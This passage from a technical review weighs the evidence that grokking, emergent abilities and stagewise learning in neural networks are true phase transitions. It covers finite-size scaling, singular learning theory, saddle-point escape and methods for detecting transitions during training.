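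Bi and colleagues compute the order parameter from the network's activations on questions outside the training set. They find the directions in which these activations vary most, divide the variance along the top five by the variance along all the others, and take the natural logarithm. The result is 0 if the top five directions hold half of the variance and about 2.2 if they hold 90 per cent. It increases when a network replaces a diffuse representation with a few periodic patterns.

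Their main sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions, with 50 random seeds at each point, which makes 6,500 networks. A follow-up used six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 closely spaced fractions:

| Measurement | Main sweep | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Training fraction at which the Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Evidence for unlimited growth over saturation (difference in AIC) | 11.4 | 16.8 |
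| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite *p* | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The third row tests for a crossover. At each *p*, Bi and colleagues measured how much the order parameter varies between seeds and took the highest value. This peak should level off as *p* increases in a crossover, but keep growing as a power of *p* at a true transition. They fitted a saturating curve and a power law to the peaks and compared the fits with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard score for comparing models. Both curves have two parameters, so the comparison depends only on their errors. Assuming each prime contributes one peak, the saturating curve had about 2.4 times the squared error of the power law in the main sweep and 16 times in the follow-up.

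Bi and colleagues conclude that a smooth crossover describes grokking in this network poorly, but they leave the order of the transition open. The main sweep somewhat favoured a continuous transition, while the negative minimum of U in the follow-up suggests a first-order one. However, a few extreme runs can also make U negative, and the 50 seeds at each point never split into the two groups expected when two phases coexist.

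The evidence has weak points. The largest prime is only 7.5 times the smallest, so a peak that levels off beyond *p* = 400 could have looked like a power law. The Binder cumulant, U, is also harder to interpret than for a magnet, because this order parameter isn't symmetric around zero. Adding a constant to the order parameter changes U, and the order parameter's zero point depends on the choice of five directions. Using three directions gave similar crossings, but using ten weakened the result. The crossings are still meaningful if the order parameter follows the standard scaling form, but Bi and colleagues could not confirm this. The results of their attempts at data collapse depended on the method and showed signs of overfitting, and estimates of 1/ν from pairs of sizes ranged from 0.5 to 3.0. The growth in variance between seeds is stronger evidence, because that variance doesn't depend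 on the zero point.

The runs may also have been too short, and half-trained networks can create a false boundary, as Bal's control experiment showed. Every run had at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples. At a training fraction of 0.4, that is about 18,000 passes through the data for *p* = 53 but only 325 for *p* = 397. However, the runs were long enough by the rule that Pracher and colleagues found. The product of the learning rate, weight decay and number of steps was 20, and generalisation needed a value of about 1.

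The position of the boundary also fits with a different experiment, in which Tian and colleagues saw grokking appear between 64 and 70 per cent coverage. A random sample of 39 to 42 per cent of the questions contains *a* + *b* or *b* + *a* for about 63 to 66 per cent of the sums.

### Grokking as slow relaxation

A liquid that cools too fast to crystallise becomes a glass, which then slowly moves towards a more stable arrangement without crossing any sharp boundary. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) argues that grokking is such a process. The network fits its training set so quickly that it is left far from equilibrium, where the gradients are small and further change is slow.

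Zhang and colleagues' evidence is a map of entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight settings with a given training loss and test accuracy. They sampled it for a one-layer transformer on three tasks modulo 67. A first-order transition should appear as two regions of high entropy with a dip between them. On the two tasks that the network could learn, they found no dip between memorising and generalising. At low training loss, the most common kind of network generalised, and its test accuracy changed continuously with the loss. Ordinary training stayed far from these common networks for a long time. When they fixed the overall size of the weights at a suitable value, training closely followed the equilibrium curve, which gives the common networks' test accuracy at each loss, and the delay before generalising mostly disappeared.

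The missing dip is good evidence against a first-order barrier in this network. The continuous curve is weaker evidence, because every transition is smooth in a small system and Zhang and colleagues tested only one modulus. Their order parameter is test accuracy, which is the quantity whose jump needs explaining. Barriers exist in other networks, such as Ersoy and Wiesner's three-layer linear networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Rubin and colleagues found a first-order transition because they used a different architecture and different data.

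Bi and colleagues reply that slow relaxation alone doesn't explain why curves for different *p* cross near one training fraction. But they varied the training fraction and asked where networks end up, while Zhang and colleagues asked a different question. They trained on half of the questions, above the boundary at about 0.4, and asked why networks take so long to get there. Liquids with a sharp freezing point can also form glass, so grokking could involve both a true boundary and slow relaxation.

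### Harsh metrics

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) popularised the term "phase transition" for skills that appear as language models grow. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected that the metric often creates the jump in performance, as in the earlier example of a test requiring ten correct tokens in a row. More than 92 per cent of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, used one of two all-or-nothing metrics. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens instead of marking each whole answer right or wrong, the jumps became smooth curves.

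Small tests make the problem worse. A model with a 50 per cent chance of getting each token right gets a five-token answer right about 3 per cent of the time, so it scores zero on a 20-question test more often than not. Schaeffer and colleagues used larger tests and found that even the smallest GPT-3 models scored above chance.

Some changes still appear under a better metric. Gu and colleagues' threshold for learning facts, for example, also appears in the loss. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 language models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. On two collections of exam questions and two of mathematics problems, the models did no better than chance until their pre-training loss fell to about 2.2. On the exam questions, the probability the models assigned to the correct answer,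 a continuous measure, began to rise at the same loss.

This answers the objection about metrics, but it doesn't make the change a phase transition. Scores climb gradually above the threshold, so the curve has at most a kink. When Du and colleagues plot score against loss, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters follow the same curve, so the bend doesn't get sharper as models grow. Finite-size scaling would require it to sharpen if model size were the right measure of system size.

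Tests for jumps can also miss them. Schaeffer and colleagues used a score that divides the total improvement by the typical step between models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models (2025)*, a survey, points out that results of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent score 85/10 = 8.5, below their cut-off, although the last step looks like a jump. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) used a much finer measure of success and still found some skills that grow faster than the usual scaling law predicts.

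### Two groups of runs behind one average

Most scaling curves use one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from 200 random seeds at each size. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. Whether a scaling curve looked smooth or abrupt depended on the seed.

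Averaging scores across runs hides the split between runs that succeed and runs that fail. Suppose 30 per cent of runs succeed at one model size and 70 per cent at the next, and that successful runs score 90 per cent and failed ones score zero. The average rises from 27 to 63 per cent, although no run scores close to either number. The most common score jumps from zero to 90 per cent, even though the chance of success has changed only moderately. In the addition experiment, the chance of success mostly rose gradually with size, but a group of successful runs appeared suddenly, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer, well before most runs succeeded.

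The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any token of the answer, so they are not an artefact of harsh scoring. They also appeared in a larger model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then continued training it on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With 5 per cent exam questions, most of the 80 runs scored close to zero because they didn't produce valid answers. With 10 per cent, the runs split into two groups, and above 20 per cent, all scored at about the level of guessing or higher.

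One would expect a small system near a first-order transition to show two groups whose proportions shift gradually. The decisive test would be whether the shift happens over a narrower range of settings in larger systems. Zhao and colleagues could not test this in the addition experiment, because model size was the setting they varied. There is a hint of it in an experiment on English grammar, where the three-layer runs formed a single group with an accuracy of about 70 per cent, whereas most six-layer runs reached 100 per cent and some scored zero. But this compares only two sizes, and the smaller models may have been unable to learn either rule.

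### Coarse grids and logarithmic axes

GPT-3's publicly available versions had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Any improvement between the last two looks like a jump, although the larger model is 26 times the size of the smaller one. Logarithmic axes also make a steady rise look sudden. Suppose a score rises in direct proportion to model size and reaches 100 per cent at 100 billion parameters. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 100 billion, the left half shows a rise from 1 to 10 per cent and the right half a rise from 10 to 100.

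The obvious remedy is to sample more points near the supposed boundary. In Bi and colleagues' follow-up, a finer grid narrowed the spread of the crossings to a third of its earlier value, but it also overturned the first impression that the transition was continuous.

An S-shaped curve has a midpoint however gradual the change is, so fitting one doesn't show that the change is a true phase transition. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, fitted such a curve to 210 runs on modular addition and placed the boundary between memorising and grokking at a weight decay of 0.0158, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.0109 to 0.0200. This estimate is for one training length. Verma also trained larger transformers, but left the full scaling test to later work.

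### The claim for a 3.6-million-parameter transformer

In November 2025, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reported a transition during the training of a transformer with 3.6 million parameters that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The experiment used five seeds. The training loss fell smoothly, but several statistics of the generated text changed together around epochs 230 to 250 (an epoch is one pass through the data). The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, the number of different misspelled words peaked and then collapsed, and correct words became more evenly spread through the text.

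Using several measures is sensible, but these aren't independent because they all come from the same generated text. By default, the model also wrote the most probable character at each step. If there is one main rival and the right character's probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the model switches to writing the right character, and everything after it can change too. Continuous statistics of the text can therefore jump while the model's probabilities change smoothly, which is another form of Schaeffer and colleagues' objection.

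The paper interprets the peak in misspellings as a sign of a barrier. A simpler explanation is that the model began to write more varied text before it could spell. The experiment used only one model size, leaving finite-size scaling to future work, and made no comparison with a smooth crossover. Its control parameter was training time, so even a confirmed jump would not establish a boundary between separately trained networks. The evidence supports a rapid change in what the model writes, but not a phase transition.

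### How the main results compare

The table leaves out the jumps in the two-feature model and the three-layer linear network because they are exact properties of the lowest loss and need no large-size limit. Some theoretical results are in a separate group because their derivations contain unproved steps or approximations. "Abrupt in appearance only" means that no test has yet shown the change sharpening with size, so some of these results may still turn out to be phase transitions.

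| Status | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proved in a limit | Specialisation in a committee machine that makes optimal use of its data | Aubin and colleagues proved the formula that gives the boundary |
| Proved in a limit | Change in curvature that reveals a hard direction to gradient descent | Montanari and Wang proved the change, but not the training that follows it |
| Calculated in a limit, not fully proved | Specialisation of attention heads | Catteau and colleagues' theory agrees with networks of up to 6,000 dimensions |
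| Calculated in a limit, not fully proved | Representation of every feature above a critical width | Guo and colleagues' approximation predicts how the boundary moves, but fluctuations have no clear peak |
| Supported by size scaling | Grokking in modular addition as the training fraction rises | Bi and colleagues found shared crossings and a growing peak; the order is unknown |
| Supported by size scaling, in part | Solving new regression tasks as the number of training tasks rises | Raventós and colleagues found a steeper change with more training data |
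| Abrupt in appearance only | Learning facts above a threshold mixing ratio | The change also appears in the loss |
| Abrupt in appearance only | Induction heads as repetition increases | Aoyama and colleagues mapped the boundary at one model size |
| Abrupt in appearance only | Grokking as weight decay increases | Verma fitted a midpoint |
| Abrupt in appearance only | Exam scores below a pre-training loss of 2.2 | Du and colleagues found the same bend at every model size |
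| Abrupt in appearance only | Adding numbers longer than those in training | Zhao and colleagues found two groups of runs, also in the loss |
| Abrupt in appearance only | Word formation in a 3.6-million-parameter transformer | One model size, and measures that all come from the same text |

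## Does a boundary between trained networks appear as a sudden change during one training run?

A developer usually watches a single network train at fixed settings, so a boundary between trained networks helps them only if a corresponding change happens during training. In small models, some boundaries also appear as sudden changes during a training run, others never do, and some sudden changes occur without a corresponding boundary.

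The amount of data is the most natural link between a boundary separating trained networks and a sudden change during one training run. A network that gets fresh examples at every step sees more data the longer it trains, so it could change suddenly when the amount of data it has seen crosses a threshold. The most developed theory of this link comes from Bayesian statistics.

### Accuracy against complexity

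Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how the most probable weights change as the number of examples, n, grows. As in the replica method, a group of similar weight settings can be probable because it fits the data well or because it is large. The probability of a setting with average loss L is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL).

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the size of such a group. (In this section λ is not the strength of weight decay.) Near a minimum of the loss, the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a volume that shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero. If the loss rises with the square of the distance in some direction, the permitted range in that direction shrinks as √ε, which adds 1/2 to λ. A direction in which the loss rises with the fourth power adds only 1/4, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss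 adds nothing. A minimum with many such free directions is degenerate and has a low λ. λ can also be read as a measure of complexity, because a solution with a low λ leaves more of the weights unspecified.

With n examples, the settings that matter are those within about 1/n of the minimum, and their volume is about n^(−λ). The whole group then has a probability of roughly e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives its free energy,

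F ≈ nL + λ log n,

plus smaller terms. The solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable one. The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple solution with a higher loss can win when data are scarce, but the more accurate one wins in the end.

Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A's and a coefficient 5 higher. B gains 0.01n from its better fit and loses 5 log n from its complexity. The two are equally probable when n/log n = 5/0.01 = 500, which gives n ≈ 4,170.

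| Examples (n) | B's gain from fit | B's loss from complexity | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 35.0 | 40.8 | 330 to 1 for A |
| 4,000 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 4 to 1 for A |
| 4,500 | 45.0 | 42.1 | 19 to 1 for B |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | 1,700 to 1 for B |

If both differences between the solutions were ten times larger, the crossing would stay in the same place, but the odds would shift over about a tenth of the range. A true transition must get sharper in this way as networks grow, and this one would if larger networks have larger differences between their solutions.

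### Pentagons and hexagons

Chen, Lau and colleagues tested the formula on the toy model of superposition, with six features, two dimensions and exactly one active feature per input. Its solutions include regular polygons, in which the network represents some features with directions of equal length and drops the rest. They calculated a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7 for the pentagon, and a loss of 0.0482 and a λ of 8.5 for the hexagon. The λ values differ by 1.5 because three parameters, the sixth feature's two weights and its bias, are fixed in the hexagon but free to vary in the pentagon.

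These values alone put the crossing near 445 examples. But the prior, the probability of the weights before any data, is higher for small weights, and the hexagon has larger weights than the pentagon. This adds a constant to the hexagon's free energy and moves the crossing to 601. When the researchers sampled from the posterior, the distribution of the weights given the data, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. The formula therefore works here, though the constant, which the theory treats as minor, raised the predicted crossing by about a third.

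They then trained networks by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting many of them near a square. The loss fell in sudden drops between plateaus, and the plateaus matched the polygons they had calculated. They saw eight kinds of jump, most of them between variants of the square with different biases. One sequence led from a square to a pentagon and then to a pentagon that also outputs the average value of the missing feature.

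None of the networks jumped from the pentagon to the hexagon during training, even though this is the clearest Bayesian transition in the model. By the formula, the hexagon is more than a thousand times as probable as the pentagon at 1,000 examples. Chen, Lau and colleagues suggest that such a jump may be possible but very unlikely at any one step, for instance because a barrier separates the two shapes.

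In the other direction, they propose that every jump in training has a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions, which they call its Bayesian antecedent. Their analysis supports this for six of the eight jumps. It is inconclusive for the other two, whose Bayesian transitions would occur at such small n that the formula is unreliable. All eight jumps lowered the loss and raised the estimated λ, as the hypothesis requires, but this is a fairly weak test because older theories of linear networks also predict that training moves from simple solutions to complex ones.

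A jump during training can also occur with a different amount of data than its antecedent. According to the formula, the pentagon that outputs the average becomes more probable than the plain one only at about 1,600 examples, but networks made this jump when trained on 1,000. Gradient descent lowers the loss, and its update rule has no counterpart to the λ log n term. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that there is little reason in advance to expect gradient descent to prefer degenerate solutions, although evidence that it does is growing.

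### The same model at lower sparsity

In a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, Neubauer and Assis also varied the sparsity. They trained 4,000 networks with six on/off features and two dimensions, using 200 random seeds for each combination of ten sparsities and two kinds of starting weights. The best solution they found was a hexagon at sparsities above about 0.96, an irregular pentagon at 0.94 and a square at 0.81.

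This is a phase diagram in sparsity, but training often did not produce the arrangement it predicts. Networks that started near a square seldom became hexagons, even where the hexagon was best. If a feature started with small weights and a large negative bias, its output stayed at zero and often never recovered. Networks that started as hexagons did better, and some turned into squares at sparsity 0.81. The final arrangement therefore depends on the starting point as well as the data.

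Solutions with lower loss again tended to have higher λ. Neubauer and Assis describe the project as incomplete and warn that the absolute values of their estimates depend heavily on the estimator's settings.

### When one curvature sets both thresholds

Catteau and colleagues derived an exact relationship between the amount of data and training time for their attention model, in which heads specialise once there is enough data. Suppose the heads' overlap m with the strongest feature starts near zero. A small overlap lowers the average loss by Cm²/2, where C is the curvature of the loss in that direction.

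For a network trained to the minimum on a fixed dataset, α examples per dimension contribute a gain of αCm²/2, and weight decay of strength μ costs μm²/2. Zero overlap stops being the best nearby solution when the gain exceeds the cost, so the critical amount of data is

α_c = μ/C.

For a network that trains on fresh data without weight decay, the same curvature makes the overlap grow as e^(Cτ), where τ is the training time. If the starting weights have size s and there are *d* dimensions, the overlap starts at about s/√*d*. It becomes noticeable after a time of about

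τ = log(√*d*/s)/C.

Doubling C therefore halves both the data threshold and the time to specialisation. In a simulation with 5,000 dimensions, one feature and two heads, both fell close to their predicted values. The result holds under these conditions:

- All features vary around zero, so that zero overlap is a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions.
- It covers only the first specialisation, along the strongest feature.
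- Training follows the exact gradient of the average loss in infinitesimal steps, with no weight decay.
- The number of dimensions goes to infinity first, and then the size of the starting weights goes to zero.
- On the data side, α and the weight decay are both very large and keep a fixed ratio, so the heads don't fit noise.

Catteau and colleagues expect the mechanism to hold in more realistic cases, with different numbers. Even in the ideal case, though, s affects when specialisation happens but not the data threshold α_c. With 5,000 dimensions, reducing s from 0.001 to 0.0001 delays specialisation by about a fifth. Catteau and colleagues also warn that some changes in capability may have purely dynamical causes and no data threshold.

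### Stages in small transformers

Nobody can list the solutions of a language model as one can list polygons, but one can estimate λ at each checkpoint. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, did this for a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They placed a boundary wherever the curve of λ was briefly flat, and then looked for changes in the model within each stage:

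| Training steps | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicting the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token, the first part of the induction mechanism |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, and with them in-context learning |
| After 17,000 | No change identified |

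During the second stage, before induction heads were visible, the heads that would later form the mechanism started to write to and read from the same directions, although their attention patterns had hardly changed.

In a second transformer, which learned regression tasks from examples in the prompt, λ fell during two long stages in which many weights in its normalisation layers went to zero. It also fell in the third stage of the language model's training. In the standard Bayesian transition, the loss falls and λ rises, so it doesn't describe these stages. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full explanation an open problem.

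They found similar stages with other random seeds. The results are good evidence that the kind of solution changes during training and that λ tracks many of the changes. They aren't evidence of a boundary that depends on the amount of data, because the study didn't train separate models on datasets of different sizes and offers the Bayesian theory only as an analogy.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. In its example, a simulated mouse has to find cheese in a grid, and the cheese is in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. During training, the mouse first moves up or left at random, then heads for the corner and takes the cheese if it lies on the way, and finally goes straight to the cheese. The network's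 estimated λ jumps at each change in behaviour, then drifts downward in the last stage while the behaviour stays almost the same. Elliott and colleagues say that the precise relation between the posterior and the results of gradient descent is still unknown.

### The sudden arrival of syntax in BERT

The grammatical attention heads in BERT allow a more direct comparison, because researchers have studied them both across dataset sizes and over the course of training. In the experiment described earlier, Catteau and colleagues found that these heads appear once the dataset is large enough. They adapted that experiment from *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), which followed the same kind of head during training.

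In the full-sized, 12-layer BERT, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps in all three runs. The attention heads' score for linking grammatically related words jumped at the start of the drop. Soon afterwards, the model got better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The jumps also appeared in continuous measures, so they were not caused by all-or-nothing scoring.

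A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the wait. The model trained on 256 sequences of up to 512 tokens per step, so it had processed up to 2.6 billion tokens before the jump. In Catteau and colleagues' experiment, repeated passes over fewer than 8 million tokens were enough for the heads to form. The comparison is rough because their model was smaller and their training schedule was different.

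To test whether the heads matter, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalises or rewards attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

| Grammatical attention | Loss on masked words | Accuracy on grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
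| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

With a permanent penalty, neither jump occurred. Some of the damage may come from the penalty itself, because it still restricted the model's attention at the end of training. A brief penalty made the jump happen earlier and slightly lowered the loss, but this advantage faded in longer runs. The researchers think the brief penalty gave the model time to learn a competing strategy, which appears at about 6,000 steps when grammatical attention is penalised.

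When they kept the penalty until after that point and then removed it, grammatical attention never jumped in the runs they followed. Removing it while the competing strategy was forming produced the worst models. All these models were trained on the same data as the ordinary ones and, after the penalty ended, with the same loss, but they learned different representations. A phase diagram with only data and final settings on its axes would put them at the same point as the ordinary models.

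### Slow escape from a saddle point

Training loss can stay nearly flat for a long time and then drop suddenly even when there is no boundary in the data. This can happen because gradient descent is slow to leave the flat region around a saddle point, as in Montanari and Wang's phase-retrieval example.

Consider a chain of r weights, one per layer, all of the same small size *a*. The output is the input multiplied by all of them. The slope for each weight contains the product of the other r − 1, so at first each grows at the rate

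Γ*a*^(r−1),

where Γ measures how strongly the target is correlated with the input. A single weight grows steadily, and two weights grow exponentially. With three or more, growth is at first far slower than exponential and then accelerates sharply. The table gives the time for the weights to reach 0.1, in units of 1/Γ:

| Layers with small weights (r) | Starting size 0.01 | Starting size 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
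| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 500,000 |

In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) proved that the same scaling holds for nonlinear networks with smooth activations such as tanh and GeLU. The scaling depends on the number of layers that start with small weights, not on the total depth. Within a column of the table, the delay varies by a factor of more than 50,000, even though the data and target are the same.

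Repeated escapes from saddles can make the loss fall in several steps. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) describes a model in which each skill grows along an S-shaped curve and more frequent skills grow first. The loss drops as one skill is learned, then stays flat until the next starts to grow quickly. Learning several features does not always produce several drops, however. In Rawal and DeWeese's single-output networks, all the teacher's features leave the first saddle together.

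It is less clear how far this explains transformers. According to *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), theories that explain transformers' loss plateaus by saddle points have had to assume simplified attention and starting weights close to zero. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) has since studied escapes from saddle points in multi-head softmax attention, but on an artificial task. Rawal and DeWeese's theorem covers only fully connected networks and requires a target correlated with the input from the start.

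Slow escape can also create a boundary that depends on when training stops, like the edge of the memorisation region in Pracher and colleagues' maps. In the three-layer example, if every network trains for 500/Γ, only networks with starting weights above about 0.002 learn the feature. Doubling the training time moves this boundary to about 0.001, whereas a boundary set by the data would not move.

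## What measurements reveal a transition while a language model is training?

Many sudden changes barely show in the training loss, because it averages over a very large number of predictions. If the loss on one token in a thousand falls from 5 to 1, the average falls by only 0.004. If researchers already understand the mechanism that is forming, they can track it directly. Otherwise, they have to look for unusual changes in the model's outputs, weights or activations, and then work out what those changes mean.

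### Tracking a known mechanism

Induction heads are the best-studied case. Aoyama and colleagues used the prefix-matching score as their order parameter, which measures whether a head attends to the correct token. Olsson and colleagues described the sudden formation of these heads in 2022 and also measured the resulting behaviour with an in-context learning score. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this score is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. If the two losses are 2.6 and 3.0, the score is −0.4, so the extra 450 tokens of context helped. The subtraction removes most of the effect of the model's general knowledge of language, which lowers both losses.

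In Olsson and colleagues' models, the score changed sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, when the heads formed. The training loss showed only a small bump. Both scores therefore detect the change as it happens but give no advance warning.

Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause the improvement by altering the network. An induction head normally relies on a head in an earlier layer that records which token came before each token. The researchers built this step into the attention calculation. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the change came earlier. A sharp improvement can also come from the combined effect of many heads that each develop gradually, as in controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024).

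In grokking, a targeted measure can move well before behaviour does. Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how a trained network adds two numbers modulo *p*. It represents each number by waves that repeat every *p* steps and combines them with the identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*),

where *w* is 2π/*p* times a whole number. Because the waves repeat every *p* steps, *a* + *b* and its remainder give the same value. Once they knew the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier checkpoints and measure how much of it was in place. It had grown gradually while accuracy on unseen questions stayed low. The accuracy jumped when the mechanism was complete and the network was discarding its memorised answers.

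A progress measure is a number computed from a model's internals that changes continuously as a mechanism forms. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to define theirs, so it could serve as a warning only in later runs that learn the same mechanism. In language models, too, internal changes can come before improvements in performance. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that the attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before the models' factual knowledge improved. In BERT, attention to grammatical relations jumped before accuracy on grammar did. But these measures can't detect a mechanism that nobody has thought to look for.

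### Comparing what successive checkpoints write

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, adapted a method from physics that needs no target. They give the model a fixed prompt and compare the probabilities of its possible continuations before and after a given point in training. If a continuation x has probability P(x) before that point and Q(x) after it, the distance between the two distributions is

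D = ½ Σₓ (P(x) − Q(x))² / (P(x) + Q(x)).

D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no continuation in common. If a model can only answer "yes" or "no" and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.1, D is 0.64. If it falls from 0.55 to 0.45, D is only 0.01, so small changes barely affect D. A peak in D marks a possible transition. A real model has too many possible continuations to list, so the researchers estimate D from samples.

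They applied the method to Pythia checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart, using 20 passages of web text and seven very short prompts such as "I" and "?". With six checkpoints on each side of the comparison, D peaked at the start of training, when the model learns fastest, and again near step 80,000. The weights of one layer also changed quickly around that step.

Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints gave sharper peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 for the short prompts, but these were false alarms. Each came from a single checkpoint with very different outputs, and the next checkpoint behaved almost as before. Averaging over more checkpoints suppresses such outliers but delays the signal. With six checkpoints on each side, a developer would have to wait about 5,500 steps after a change before computing D there, which is more than 11 billion tokens at Pythia's batch size.

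A peak also doesn't reveal its cause. In another experiment, Arnold and colleagues used a number as the prompt and varied the number instead of the checkpoint. The outputs of every Pythia model they tested changed abruptly between the prompts 2020 and 2021, probably because Pythia's tokeniser splits the numbers from 2021 onwards into two tokens. The timing of the peaks during training also varied between prompts, so the choice of prompts determines which changes the method can find.

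### Searching weights, features and single predictions

Hoogland and colleagues identified the stages in their small transformers by estimating the local learning coefficient, which measures the complexity of a solution. Wang and colleagues (2025) refined the method by estimating the coefficient for one attention head at a time in a two-layer model. The curves for different types of head separated during training, which led the researchers to a circuit that recognises common sequences of tokens even when other tokens come between them. This circuit had not been described before, so a targeted score could not have found it. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers have so far matched changes in the coefficient to known events only after training, and that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition.

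Another approach is to track individual features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activations down into a large dictionary of feature directions, only a few of which are active at once. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Ge and colleagues used such dictionaries across checkpoints and found that features for particular tokens and surface patterns form before abstract ones. However, a feature's direction keeps drifting after its meaning has settled, so a researcher comparing two checkpoints can mistake an old feature that has moved for a new one.

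Researchers can also track many separate loss curves instead of the average loss. Chang and colleagues (2024) followed the loss on one million tokens of unseen text across five training runs. Some tokens showed sudden rises or falls at the same points in different runs, which are unlikely to be due to chance. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways, and found concepts that the model learned abruptly while the average loss showed nothing unusual. These methods date a change precisely, but researchers can recognise it only once the curves extend past it.

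### Early signals of grokking

Some researchers have looked for earlier, general signals. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, trained two-layer transformers on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They measured how strongly the training loss oscillated in the first 400 steps. A map of these oscillations looked much like a map of accuracy on unseen questions after 10,000 steps. This resemblance is the main evidence, and it is weaker than a count of correct and false predictions would be. High learning rates can also increase the oscillations without leading to generalisation.

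Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery*, proposed a more general signal. A small statistical model, the probe, describes a layer's activations as several round clouds of equal size. The centres of all the clouds start at the same point. Let β be 1 divided by the variance of a cloud, and let V be the variance of the activations in the direction where they vary most. The centres move apart only when β is larger than

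β_c = 1/V,

in other words, when the activations spread more widely in some direction than a single cloud can cover. The ratio β/β_c therefore passes 1 when the probe can first split the activations into clusters. Computing it requires no labels and no knowledge of the mechanism.

Yang tested the ratio on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97 from 30 per cent of the questions, with three seeds per setting:

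| Weight decay | Ratio passes 1 | Network generalises |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Step 37 | Step 8,900 |
| 0.3 | Step 36 | Step 38,150 |
| 0 | Step 36 | Not within 50,000 steps |

The signal appears thousands of steps before generalisation, but it also appears in networks that never generalise in the time allowed. The networks without weight decay ended with a higher ratio than the others. Yang argues that the ratio and the weight decay together predict whether and when grokking will occur, but the table suggests that nearly all of the predictive power comes from the weight decay. The waiting time scaled roughly as the weight decay to the power −1.23, which is close to the inverse relation that Pracher and colleagues found.

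Verma used two measures that take less compute, both based on attention patterns: the average similarity between the patterns of different heads, and how much the heads differ in how widely they spread their attention. In small transformers learning modular arithmetic, the similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time of grokking, then fell to 0.88 as the heads took on different roles. Test accuracy stayed high during this fall, so the similarity revealed a later change in representation that accuracy did not show. Verma makes no claim about language models.

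### The label-free ratio on Pythia

Yang also used Pythia, but froze the 160-million-parameter model and trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one of its layers. The transition occurred in the autoencoder, around step 261 of 20,000.

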